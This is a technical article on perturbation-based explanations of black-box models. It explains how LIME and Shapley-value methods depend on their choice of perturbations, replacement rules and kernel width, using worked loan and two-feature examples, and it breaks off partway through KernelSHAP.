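# Perturbation-based explanations of black-box models and how the choice of perturbations limits their attributions

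## How explanation by perturbation works, and what a perturbation space is

Perturbation-based explanation techniques work out which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. An analyst changes parts of the input, runs the model on each altered version and records how much the output changes. The technique uses these results to compute an attribution for each part of the input, a number that measures how much that part contributed to the original output. The techniques need only inputs and outputs, so they work even on a model whose internals are secret or too large to read. The best known are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the altered inputs and their outputs, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides credit among the parts using a rule from game theory.

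Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. The model receives a row of values about the applicant, such as income, existing debt, age and years in the current job, and returns a score from 0 to 100. Each value is called a feature, and submitting a row to get a score is called a query. An applicant aged 58, with thirty years in the same job and a debt of 12,000, scores 62 and wants to know how much the debt affected the score. An analyst can copy the row, change the debt to 4,000, the average among the bank's customers, and query the model again. If the new score is 71, the debt lowered the applicant's score by 9 points, and its attribution is −9.

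The figure of 4,000 was not fixed by the model, though. With a debt of zero, the score might have been 80 and the attribution −18. Both numbers describe the model correctly, but they compare the application with different alternatives. If debt matters only for people on low incomes, the effect of changing it also depends on whether the analyst has changed the income. Someone therefore has to decide which features to change together and how to combine the resulting scores into one number for debt.

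In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) define a black box as a map from an input space to an output space, typically produced by an opaque learning process. They argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on what it means to vary the input, and illustrate this with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each feature. If the analyst changes feature i slightly, the output changes at the rate w_i, whatever the input was. If the analyst instead scales the feature towards zero, the output changes at the rate w_i·x_i, which is large only where the weight and the value are both large. For a score that awards half a point per thousand of income, the first method gives 0.5 for every applicant, while the second gives 15 points for someone who earns 30,000 and 40 points for someone who earns 80,000.

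In the stricter sense of the term, a black-box model is one that an analyst can query for outputs but whose internals play no part in the explanation. This sense suits LIME and most uses of SHAP, but not Fong and Vedaldi's method, which also needs the network's gradients.

### Three choices behind every method

The decisions that came up in the loan case turn out to be nearly the whole story. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, went through the literature and found 26 methods, LIME and SHAP among them, that share one mechanism: they simulate the removal of sets of features and measure the effect on the model. Three choices fix each method:

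1. how it removes features from the model;
2. which behaviour of the model it studies;
3. how it summarises the effects into an answer for each feature.

The longer journal version, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), adds that the three choices are independent. Any way of removing features can be combined with any behaviour and any summary, and a method is not fully specified without all three. The paper builds more than 60 new methods by combining these choices in new ways.

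Most models, including the bank's, need a value for every feature, so removing features requires a convention. The coalition S is the set of features that keep their original values in a query, and R is the set of features removed. A removal convention turns the model f, which takes complete rows, into a function F(x_S) that gives an output when only the coalition's values are known. For a fixed input x that we want to explain, the value function is v(S) = F(x_S). When S contains every feature, v(S) should equal the model's output f(x).

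The model behaviour being explained can vary. An applicant cares about the score itself, or perhaps a simple transformation of it such as the log-odds of approval. A regulator might care about error, in which case the quantity to explain is −ℓ(F(x_S), y), where y is the actual outcome (the applicant repaid or did not) and ℓ measures how wrong the output was. Averaging this quantity over all the bank's customers shows which columns make the model accurate in general. A feature can contribute positively to one of these targets and negatively to another. For example, a column that raises an applicant's score also raises the error if the applicant later defaults. LIME and the standard forms of SHAP explain the single prediction.

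A summary is necessary because the number of coalitions doubles with every feature. Four features give 16 coalitions, and thirty give more than a billion. The summary that takes the least computation removes one feature from the complete input and takes the difference, v(D) − v(D without i), where D is the set of all features. The opposite approach starts with no features and adds one, v({i}) − v(∅). The two can disagree completely. Suppose that removing a feature means recording it as "none", and that the bank gives 20 points to anyone who has a guarantor or a deposit, with no extra points for having both. For an applicant with both, removing either one doesn't change the score, so each gets an attribution of 0. Adding either one to an empty application raises the score by 20, so each gets 20. Shapley values, the summary used in SHAP, average a feature's effect over coalitions of every size.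 LIME takes its attributions from a fitted linear model. RISE, a method for images, averages the output over the queries in which the feature was kept.

For all their variety, these summaries have a common form. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write each of them as a linear combination of the value function,

attribution of i = Σ_S A_iS · v(S),

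where the sum runs over all coalitions and the numbers A_iS depend on the summary. For the remove-one-feature summary, A_iS is 1 for the complete set, −1 for the set that lacks only i, and 0 everywhere else. For the Banzhaf value, another division rule from game theory, it is 1/2^(d−1) for every coalition that contains i and −1/2^(d−1) for every coalition that does not, with d the number of features. LIME's version depends on the details of its least-squares fit. An attribution of this kind is thus a weighted sum of outputs at particular inputs. Whatever the model does at an input with no weight in the sum, the attribution stays the same.

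To cover methods that use gradients as well, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of perturbations, and a conservation rule for methods that pass credit backwards through a network. It concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that disagreement between two attributions of the same prediction is evidence about the model only to the extent that both rest on the same choices. The three-way division is enough for methods that only query the model.

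### The three parts of a perturbation space

A method's perturbation space consists of the altered inputs on which it may query the model and the weights it gives them. The space has three parts: the units the method switches on and off, the replacement rule that determines what stands in for a unit that is off, and the weights on the different combinations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, draws much the same distinction between a perturbation's "scope" (which parts of the input change) and its "function" (how they change). The weights must be specified separately because two methods with the same scope and function can still concentrate on different combinations.

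Suppose an input x is divided into d units. A mask is a string of d ones and zeros, with a one for each unit that keeps its value, so each mask corresponds to a coalition S. The replacement rule q is a probability distribution over values for the removed units R. If the rule always inserts the same value, q puts all its probability on one point. If the coalition has weight π(S), the altered input that combines x_S with particular replacement values x_R has weight π(S)·q(x_R). Every input with a weight above zero belongs to the perturbation space.

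The natural unit to perturb is a column in a table, and a word or group of words in text. Single pixels in an image are too many and too small, so software first groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) complain that explainers mostly use default units, although the units determine what the explanation can refer to. An edge-based segmenter may split a face into patches that mean nothing to a person, and a list of separate words loses their order.

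If a numerical column in a table counts as "kept" only when its exact value stays the same, then for a food with 70 g of sugar per 100 g, both 0 g and 100 g count equally as "removed". Sokol and Flach point out that people think in ranges, such as high sugar content. LIME therefore divides each numerical column into bins and counts a column as kept when its value lies in the same bin as the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a theoretical study of LIME, describes bins that follow the quantiles of the training data, which is the default. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) mentions that the localModel implementation chooses new bins for each explained input and that the iml implementation uses none. Implementations of LIME can therefore use different perturbation spaces.

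Explanation methods weight altered inputs differently. The remove-one-feature summary puts weight only on the original input and on inputs with a single unit missing. RISE hides each image region independently, with probability one half in the paper's experiments. With 50 regions, almost every query then hides between 15 and 35 of them, and practically none hides only one. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs near the original.

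A method can query the model on only a tiny fraction of its perturbation space. In the experiments of *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), LIME ran with its default of 50 superpixels and 1,000 queries, while 50 superpixels allow 2^50 masks, or about 10^15.

### Input space, data support and feasible set

The perturbation space is easy to confuse with other sets of inputs, and much of the argument about these methods concerns the differences between them.

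| Set | Contents | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | Every input the model accepts | Any row of numbers that fits the form |
| Data support | The region where real data occur | Rows like those of actual applicants |
| Feasible set | Inputs that someone has declared admissible as perturbations | Rows that pass a rule, for example that nobody has held a job for longer than their age minus 15 years |
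| Perturbation space | Altered inputs that the method may query, with their weights | Copies of this applicant's row with some values replaced |

The perturbation space is usually tiny compared with the input space. In the loan case, with four features and one fixed reference row, it contains at most 16 rows. Even a space this small can include inputs outside the data support, which many papers call the data manifold. The applicant in this case is 58 and has spent thirty years in the same job. If the analyst removes the age by inserting 23 and leaves the other features unchanged, the model receives an off-support input, an impossible 23-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The bank's model still returns a score, but the training data contained no such person to constrain it.

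The feasible set is chosen, so it need not match the data support. A 19-year-old with an income of two million breaks no rule, though the bank may never have had such a customer. A record with a mistyped date of birth is in the data but breaks the rule about years in a job. Many methods define no feasible set and query the model on whatever inputs their replacement rule produces.

Lin and colleagues measure how often a method queries the model on unrealistic inputs. For a coalition S and a region of the input space, they define Q as the probability that the filled-in input lands in the region. If the region is the data support, Q is the probability that a query for that coalition is realistic. When Q is low, two models that agree on the entire data support can receive different attributions, because most of the queries fall outside it, where the models may differ.

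How much this matters in practice depends on the model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes one problem that can arise, which it calls missingness bias. Explainers typically replace features with fixed values such as zeros or an average pixel. The resulting inputs often fall outside the training distribution, and the model's predictions then shift systematically, enough that the model misclassifies inputs that still contain the relevant features.

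### The main replacement rules

Lin and colleagues express the most common rules through a single formula. The output for a coalition is the average of the model's outputs over the fill-ins,

F(x_S) = average of f(x_S, x_R), with x_R drawn from q,

and the rules differ in q. In the table, E stands for an average and a capital X for a random draw from the data. The formulas follow Covert and colleagues, except that the one for blur is a simplified form of Fong and Vedaldi's.

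| Replacement rule | Formula | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | f(x_S, 0) | Occlusion, RISE |
| Reference values | f(x_S, r_R), with r a fixed reference input | LIME for images |
| Blur | f(x_S, blur(x)_R) | Meaningful Perturbations |
| Independent draws | E[f(x_S, X_R)], each removed feature drawn separately from its own distribution | Quantitative Input Influence |
| Joint marginal draws | E[f(x_S, X_R)], removed features drawn together, regardless of x_S | KernelSHAP |
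| Conditional draws | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | SHAP as first defined |
| Generated fill-ins | f(x_S, g_R), with g_R sampled from a generative model given x_S | FIDO-CA |

Zeros are a special case of reference values. A feature that already equals its reference value does not change when the method removes it, so it receives no credit however much the model depends on it. For example, if an applicant has no debt and the reference is zero debt, the explanation would show that having no debt contributed nothing to the score. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares perturbation choices for a model that detects floods in radar images, notes that under any constant baseline, regions whose values match the baseline can score low even when they are important.

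When parts of an image are covered, the choice of fill colour can strongly affect the classifier's prediction. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83% and covered every segment except one. When they filled each covered segment with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%. When they used black, it fell to 9%. The average colours preserved many of the edges between segments, which was apparently enough for the classifier to keep its prediction. Finer segmentation makes this problem worse, because small segments tend to be nearly uniform and filling them with their average colour barely changes them. Black is not neutral either, because using it assumes that no class is associated with black.

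Text is a little easier because many text classifiers accept input of any length, so an analyst can delete a word outright. If the model needs something in the word's place, analysts commonly insert a padding token or replace the word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) warns that these replacements, too, can take the input outside the model's training distribution, where the model may behave erratically.

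The loan case shows how the rules that draw from data differ. Suppose the analyst keeps income and removes debt, age and years in the job. Independent draws take the debt from one past applicant, the age from a second and the years in the job from a third, so the replacement values may not fit one another. Joint marginal draws take all three from one past applicant, so they fit one another but not necessarily the income that was kept. Conditional draws use only past applicants with the same income as the current one, so all the values fit together. The three rules give the same answer when the features are statistically independent, but differ when features are correlated, as columns about the same person nearly always are. Conditional draws are the hardest to carry out, because a bank may have no past applicant with exactly this income, let alone this income and age, and the analyst then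 has to estimate the conditional distribution.

For data such as images, one way to attempt a conditional draw is to have a generative model fill in the missing region to match its surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* presents LIME-G, a version of LIME that replaces the grey patches with generated content and changes nothing else. Any difference between the LIME and LIME-G heatmaps beyond sampling variation therefore comes from the replacement rule.

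Some methods avoid the problem of fill-ins. The original Interactions Method for Explanation (IME), an early method based on Shapley values, trained a separate model for every subset of features, so no query needed invented values. This requires 2^d models for d features, and Covert and colleagues observe that the outputs for partial inputs then do not come from the model being explained. INVASE blanks out features at random during training, so a zero in its inputs comes to mean "missing", whereas for the bank's model a debt of zero means no debt.

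### Why blurring and LIME's tabular rule do not fully remove a feature

Once a feature is removed, its old value should make no difference. Covert and colleagues turn this into a test. If two inputs x and x′ agree on every feature in the coalition S and differ elsewhere, then F(x, S) must equal F(x′, S). Filling in the removed features with zeros, fixed reference values or any of the three kinds of draws from the data passes the test, because the fill-in depends at most on the kept features.

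Blurring fails it. The blurred value at a pixel u is

blur(x)(u) = ∫ g(v − u)·x(v) dv,

a weighted average of the surrounding pixels v under a bell-shaped curve g. The region's own pixels go into that average, so two images that differ only inside the region generally remain different after the blur. Fine texture disappears. A mountain does not: it is large and changes slowly from one pixel to the next, and Covert and colleagues give it as an example of what blurring cannot remove.

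LIME's rule for tables has a less obvious flaw: the original value of a removed feature determines what may replace it. To remove a categorical feature, LIME draws a value other than the original one. To remove a numerical feature, it picks a bin other than the original bin and then draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. Removing a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an applicant owns a home, therefore always flips its value. Two applicants who differ only in home ownership swap values instead of becoming indistinguishable, and the model's outputs for them can stay as far apart as before.

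The rule is still useful for measuring how the score changes when a value moves into a different range, which fits LIME's definition of a kept feature. It does not measure what the score would be if the value were unknown, and this difference alone means that LIME and SHAP attributions on tables are not directly comparable. Filling each image segment with its own average colour fails the same test, because the average is computed from the pixels that are supposed to be removed.

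### Two features and three models

A small example shows how the replacement rules determine which inputs are queried. Suppose there are two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and equal in every record. They might be home ownership as recorded by a bank and by a credit agency that never disagree. Half the records are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The input to explain is (1,1). Sarpong and Commey use the same pattern, X2 = X1, to show how perturbation moves inputs away from the data.

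Now take three models:

- f = 10·x1
- h = 10·x2
- k = 10·x1 + 40·x1·(1 − x2)

Model f uses only the bank's column and model h only the agency's. Model k behaves like f, except that it adds 40 points when the bank's column is yes and the agency's is no.

| Input (x1, x2) | Share of records | f | h | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | one half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | none | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (1,0) | none | 10 | 0 | 50 |
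| (1,1) | one half | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The three models give the same output on every record, 0 for (0,0) and 10 for (1,1), so no test on such data could tell them apart, however large the dataset. The perturbation space depends on the replacement rule. The next table lists the inputs each rule produces when the method explains (1,1) and keeps only x1, and when it keeps neither feature.

| Replacement rule | Only x1 kept | Nothing kept |
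|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| Independent draws | (1,0) or (1,1), one half each | all four inputs, one quarter each |
| Joint marginal draws | (1,0) or (1,1), one half each | (0,0) or (1,1), one half each |
| Conditional draws | (1,1) | (0,0) or (1,1), one half each |
| LIME's tabular rule | (1,0) | (0,0) |

When only x1 is kept, Lin and colleagues' Q for the data support is 0 if the missing feature is set to zero, one half under joint marginal draws and 1 under conditional draws. Keeping only x2 gives the same values, with (0,1) in place of (1,0). Independent and joint marginal draws are equivalent when only one feature is missing. When both are missing, independent draws produce rows that never occur in the data half the time, while joint marginal draws never produce such rows.

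LIME's tabular rule happens to match replacement with zeros here because the explained input is (1,1) and the opposite of 1 is 0. For the input (1,0), keeping x1 and removing x2 would change x2 from 0 to 1, so LIME would query (1,1), where k returns 10. For the input (1,1), the same removal also keeps x1 at 1, but LIME queries (1,0), where k returns 50.

Only a query at (1,0) can distinguish f from k, and only a query at (1,0) or (0,1) can distinguish f from h. Of the rules in the table, only conditional draws never produce either input.

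## LIME: fitting a simple model to perturbed inputs

LIME takes its attributions from a linear model, called the surrogate, that predicts the black box's output for each altered input from the list of units that input kept. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method on the premise that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to linear around a single input.

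For one input, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the input into d units and write the original as a mask of d ones.
2. Draw n random masks.
3. Turn each mask z back into an input the model accepts, with a replacement for every unit marked zero, and record the output y.
4. Give each query a weight π, which falls as more units go missing. The rule for this weight is called the kernel, and its width (or bandwidth) ν sets how fast the weight falls.
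5. Fit a linear model that predicts y from z and counts each squared error in proportion to π.

The last step solves

minimise over β: Σ_i π_i·(y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j·z_ij)² + λ·Σ_j β_j²

and the coefficient β_j is the attribution of unit j. The second term, called a ridge penalty, pulls the coefficients towards zero, more strongly for larger λ. Ribeiro and colleagues used a different device in their own version. They first picked a fixed number of units with the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted those units by least squares, so that the user saw a short list.

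Such a list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high coefficients to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so the classifier was relying on a quirk of the dataset. The units also limit what an explanation can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no selection of patches will show why.

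### What the table, image and text versions sample

The released software implements the steps differently for each kind of data. The defaults below come from three theoretical studies of the code: *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and Mardaoui's *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021) and Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020). Here, s is the number of units removed.

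| | Tables (numerical columns) | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A column, cut into four bins at the quartiles | A superpixel | A distinct word |
| Random mask | Each column draws one of its four bins at random | Each superpixel stays with probability 1/2 | A number of words from 1 to d, all equally likely, then a random set of that size to delete |
| Removed unit | A value from a different bin | The superpixel's own mean colour, or a chosen colour | Every occurrence deleted |
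| Weight | exp(−s/(2ν²)), ν = √(0.75d) | exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))²/(2ν²)), ν = 0.25 | As for images |
| Queries | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

With four bins, a column stays in its own bin a quarter of the time, so a typical query for a table changes three out of four columns. Even a "kept" column gets a new value from the same bin. If the loan applicant's debt of 12,000 falls in the top bin, say everything above 6,000, the attribution is for having a debt above 6,000. Two applicants who share all their bins get the same explanation apart from noise, even if the model scores them differently. LIME also draws each column independently, so the perturbed rows don't preserve the correlations in the training data.

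The tabular version is hardly local, because at the default width a row in which every column has changed bins still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, regardless of the number of columns. The image kernel gives about the same weight to an image with half its superpixels missing, but only 0.0003 to one with all of them missing. The text sampler produces light edits far more often than the image sampler does, because it deletes one word as often as it deletes half of them. The text version that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed feeds the model TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare in other documents, and scales them so that the vector has length one. Deleting one word therefore changes the values of the remaining words.

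### How the sampling design fixes the coefficients

Model k from the two-feature example shows what these choices do to the result. The input is again (1,1), and the replacement values are (0,0). Suppose that LIME draws all four masks equally often and that its kernel multiplies the weight by ω for each removed feature. The tabular kernel has this form, with ω = exp(−1/(2ν²)). The four queries then have these weights:

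| Mask | Output of k | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 10 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 50 | ω |
| (0,1) | 0 | ω |
| (0,0) | 0 | ω² |

Without a penalty, and with enough queries, each coefficient is the weighted average output with the feature kept, minus the weighted average with it removed:

β_1 = (10 + 50ω)/(1 + ω) − 0 = (10 + 50ω)/(1 + ω)

β_2 = 10/(1 + ω) − 50/(1 + ω) = −40/(1 + ω)

| ω | β_1 | β_2 |
|---|---|---|
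| 1 | 30 | −20 |
| 0.6 | 25 | −25 |
| 0.25 | 18 | −32 |
| close to 0 | about 10 | about −40 |

The model is the same in every row. At ω = 1 the bank's column has the larger attribution, and below 0.6 the credit agency's column does. As ω approaches zero, the coefficients approach the differences from removing one feature at a time.

Model f, which matches k on every record, gets coefficients (10, 0) at any ω because a linear surrogate fits it exactly at all four masks. No linear surrogate fits k at all four, so the kernel determines how the error is distributed among them. At ω = 1 the surrogate predicts 20 for the original input, where the true output is 10. At ω = 0.25 it predicts 11.6 but fits worse further away. If LIME queried only (1,1) and (0,0), the regression would determine the sum of the two coefficients but not their individual values.

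The probability of drawing a mask affects the coefficients in the same way as the mask's weight, because the regression depends only on the product of the two. If the sampler removed each feature three times as often as it kept the feature, as the tabular version does with four bins, the coefficients at ω = 1 would be (40, −10).

A more flexible surrogate removes some of this dependence. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree-based one. For k, an ordinary decision tree with two splits reproduces all four outputs, so the weights would no longer matter. The user would read a small tree instead of one number per feature.

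### What LIME converges to

Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg proved the first theorem about LIME's limit in *Explaining the Explainer*, for a simplified tabular version. If the black box is linear, f(x) = a·x + b, the coefficients settle around fixed values as queries accumulate, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. Their formula for those values amounts to

β_j = a_j·(m_in − m_out),

where m_in is the weighted mean of the feature's sampled values inside the input's bin and m_out is the weighted mean outside it. A feature that the linear model ignores has a_j = 0 and so gets a coefficient of zero. For f(x) = 10x_1 − 10x_2 with ten features in all, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 for the first two and close to zero for the others. LIME found the right features with the right signs, but two slopes of equal size received very different numbers, because the input's two values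 sat in different positions relative to the data.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extends the theorem to any bounded model and to the default tabular code with the ridge penalty removed. With a very wide kernel, the limiting coefficient β_j is the average output when feature j stays in the input's bin minus the average output when it falls in another bin, the same subtraction as in the calculation for k. For a linear model, β_j does not depend on the kernel width. It equals the feature's slope times the difference between the mean of the input's bin and the average of the other bins' means.

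For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that a linear model gives

β_j = Σ a_u·(x_u − r_u), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j,

where a_u is the model's coefficient for pixel u, x_u the pixel's value and r_u its replacement. The default replacement has an odd consequence. If the model weights all the pixels of a patch equally, the differences from the patch's own mean colour add up to nothing. A model that simply totalled the brightness of a picture would receive an attribution of zero for every patch. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau obtained approximately the model's coefficient for a word times the word's TF-IDF value.

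Garreau and Mardaoui also analyzed a highly nonlinear model, a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright. With black as the replacement and a wide kernel, a superpixel that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape touches p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), or 1/8 when there are four, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. Changing the segmentation can therefore change the coefficients even though the detector stays the same.

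The theory is only a rough guide for real networks. Garreau and Mardaoui approximated each network by a linear function, using the network's average gradient along the straight line between the image and its replacement. The resulting attributions equal the sum over each superpixel of integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the network's gradients. They compared the top five superpixels from this approximation with LIME's top five using the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels shared by the two lists divided by the number of distinct superpixels in them. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier, where chance would give about 0.05. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) regard results for linear functions as reassuring sanity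 checks that leave out the complex models people most want explained.

### How bin edges and kernel width can cancel a coefficient

Under the formula for linear models on tables, changing the number of bins can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero even when the model uses that feature. Suppose that a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, the model's slope is 3 and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to 5 and has a mean of 2.5, while the other three means average −0.83. The difference is 3.33, so the coefficient is 3 × 3.33, or 10. With five bins, the input lies in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is zero whatever the slope. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports this effect for a linear model with ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to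 zero.

Kernel width can do the same. In the simplified version of LIME that *Explaining the Explainer* studied, changing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature of 10x_1 − 10x_2 from the explanation but left the first with a nonzero coefficient. That version measures distance between the actual values, so the kernel shifts the weighted means m_in and m_out, which are equal at one particular width. The default code counts changed bins instead, which prevents this for linear models but not for others. On a nonlinear model of wine data, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* found that one coefficient changed sign as the width varied. In text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative influence at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

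Papers disagree on how wide the kernel should be. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends wide kernels, because all coefficients vanish as the width goes to zero. *s-LIME* (2022) also found that surrogate weights could collapse to zero at small widths. In *OptiLIME* (2020), wider kernels made repeated runs agree better but fitted the black box less closely. In a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), however, narrower kernels more clearly recovered the built-in structure. That paper reports that no criterion is widely accepted for real data, where the true structure is unknown, and *BayLIME* (2020) found no effective way to pick the best setting. The disagreement is partly about what to explain. A wide kernel describes how the model responds to large alterations and a narrow one describes how it responds to small ones, and both descriptions can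 be right for a model like k.

### Sampling noise and dependence on the design

*Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME in a literature of more than 1,000 articles. The term covers several problems. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists changes in the input, the perturbation process, the sample and the model as sources of instability, and notes that users cannot tell which of them caused an explanation to change. *ABLE* (2025), which builds local models from pairs of adversarial inputs, also groups a new random seed with small changes to the input.

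More queries reduce the error from random sampling but not the effect of the choice of design. For k at ω = 1, the typical sampling error of each coefficient is about 20/√n, which is 0.6 points with 1,000 queries and 0.06 with 100,000. Changing the design by lowering ω to 0.25 moves the first coefficient from 30 to 18.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) gives a general estimate of a coefficient's variance, roughly 4s²/(π̄·n), where s² here is the surrogate's weighted squared error and π̄ is the average weight of a query. An analyst can run a small batch, estimate both quantities and compute how many more queries would bring a 95% interval below a width of, for example, 0.1. Halving the width takes about four times as many queries. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) instead checks the noise by running LIME several times and counting how often the confidence intervals for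 a coefficient overlap. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers a linear model's coefficients as n grows, under idealised sampling, and advises users to take a large n. These results all concern how close a run comes to the coefficients that its own settings would give with unlimited queries, so a narrow interval around 30 would not show that another kernel gives 18.

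Small weights make the noise worse, since π̄ is in the denominator. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME on one image with two random seeds and 16,384 queries each, and the two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. They trace the problem to a kernel that multiplies the weight by e^(−16), about one ten-millionth, for each missing superpixel. With 20 superpixels and half of them missing, the weight is about 10^(−70). The squared errors then add almost nothing to the objective, and the ridge penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero. This diagnosis depends on the kernel. The kernel that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default also has a width of 0.25, but it gives the same query a weight of 0.50, and they could neglect the penalty.

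Tan and colleagues' remedy is to build the kernel into the sampler. Their method keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + ω) and weights all queries equally. They prove that this version has the same limit as LIME and approaches it much faster. This does not help if ω is as small as e^(−16), because nearly every query would then be the unaltered image. Other versions of GLIME sample around the image without a replacement colour, which changes the perturbation space and therefore the limit.

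Recent work mostly tries to choose better queries. *Green LIME* applies the design of experiments, the branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take, to the sampling step. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) selects perturbations for the information they add, and argues that GLIME, BayLIME and similar methods reduce instability without eliminating it. Choosing better queries can reduce noise for the same number of queries. But if the choice also changes which inputs count and by how much, as user-declared rules do, it changes the quantity that LIME estimates.

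*Inpainting Insights* (2026) measured how well repeated runs agreed under different replacement rules. It ran each method ten times on each of 100 images, keeping the superpixels fixed but drawing new random masks. It then compared the rankings of the top ten superpixels on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, an inpainting variant called LILI scored 0.852, and LIME-G, which fills the gaps with generated content, scored 0.723. Ordinary LIME's higher repeatability is not evidence that its simpler fill is the better choice. With the bank's and the agency's columns, for example, a million queries at ω = 1 would return almost exactly (30, −20) every time.

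## Shapley values and the three ways of removing a feature

For the input (1,1), LIME gave model k coefficients anywhere from (30, −20) to about (10, −40), depending on a kernel width that the user has to choose. Shapley values have no such setting, because a formula fixes the weight of every coalition. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members according to what each one adds. In an explanation, the features are the members and the value function v gives the earnings of each coalition. The attribution of feature i is

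φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that lack i, |S| is the number of features in S, d is the total number of features, and n! stands for 1·2·…·n.

### An average over orders

The weights in the formula come from adding the features one at a time in random order. Suppose an analyst starts with a loan application in which every feature is missing and fills them in. Each feature gets credit for the change in v when the analyst adds it, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Four features can be added in 24 orders. In two of them income comes first and debt second, so the coalition {income} has a weight of 2/24 in the attribution for debt, which matches 1!·2!/4!. Debt is equally likely to be added first, second, third or last, so the coalitions of each size have a total weight of one quarter.

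For the earlier applicant with both a guarantor and a deposit, whichever is added first gets 20 points and the other gets 0. Each therefore averages 10, halfway between the 0 and the 20 from the two simpler summaries. The two attributions add up to 20 points, the difference in score between this application and an empty one.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties, or axioms. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, state them in terms of the value function:

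- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(D) − v(∅), where D is the set of all features.
- Symmetry: if adding i and adding j always lead to the same value, for every coalition that lacks both, then i and j get equal attributions.
- Null player: if adding i never changes the value of any coalition, i gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

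*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, used a different list of properties. "Local accuracy" corresponds to efficiency, and "missingness" gives zero to any feature absent from the input being explained. "Consistency" requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee claimed that these three properties suffice and that symmetry follows from them.

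The three conditions do not determine a unique attribution without symmetry. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) gave a counterexample that uses one fixed order of the features for every model and credits each feature with the change it makes in that order. This method satisfies all three conditions, but in the loan case it gives 20 points to the guarantor and none to the deposit, or the reverse, depending on the order chosen. In the thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) reached the same conclusion and fully proved uniqueness with symmetry restored as a condition.

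### KernelSHAP

The formula needs the value of all 2^d coalitions. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the result from a sample of them. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the coefficients of a weighted regression much like LIME's:

minimise over φ: Σ_S π(S)·(v(S) − φ_0 − Σ_{i in S} φ_i)²

with π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d,|S|)·|S|·(d − |S|)),

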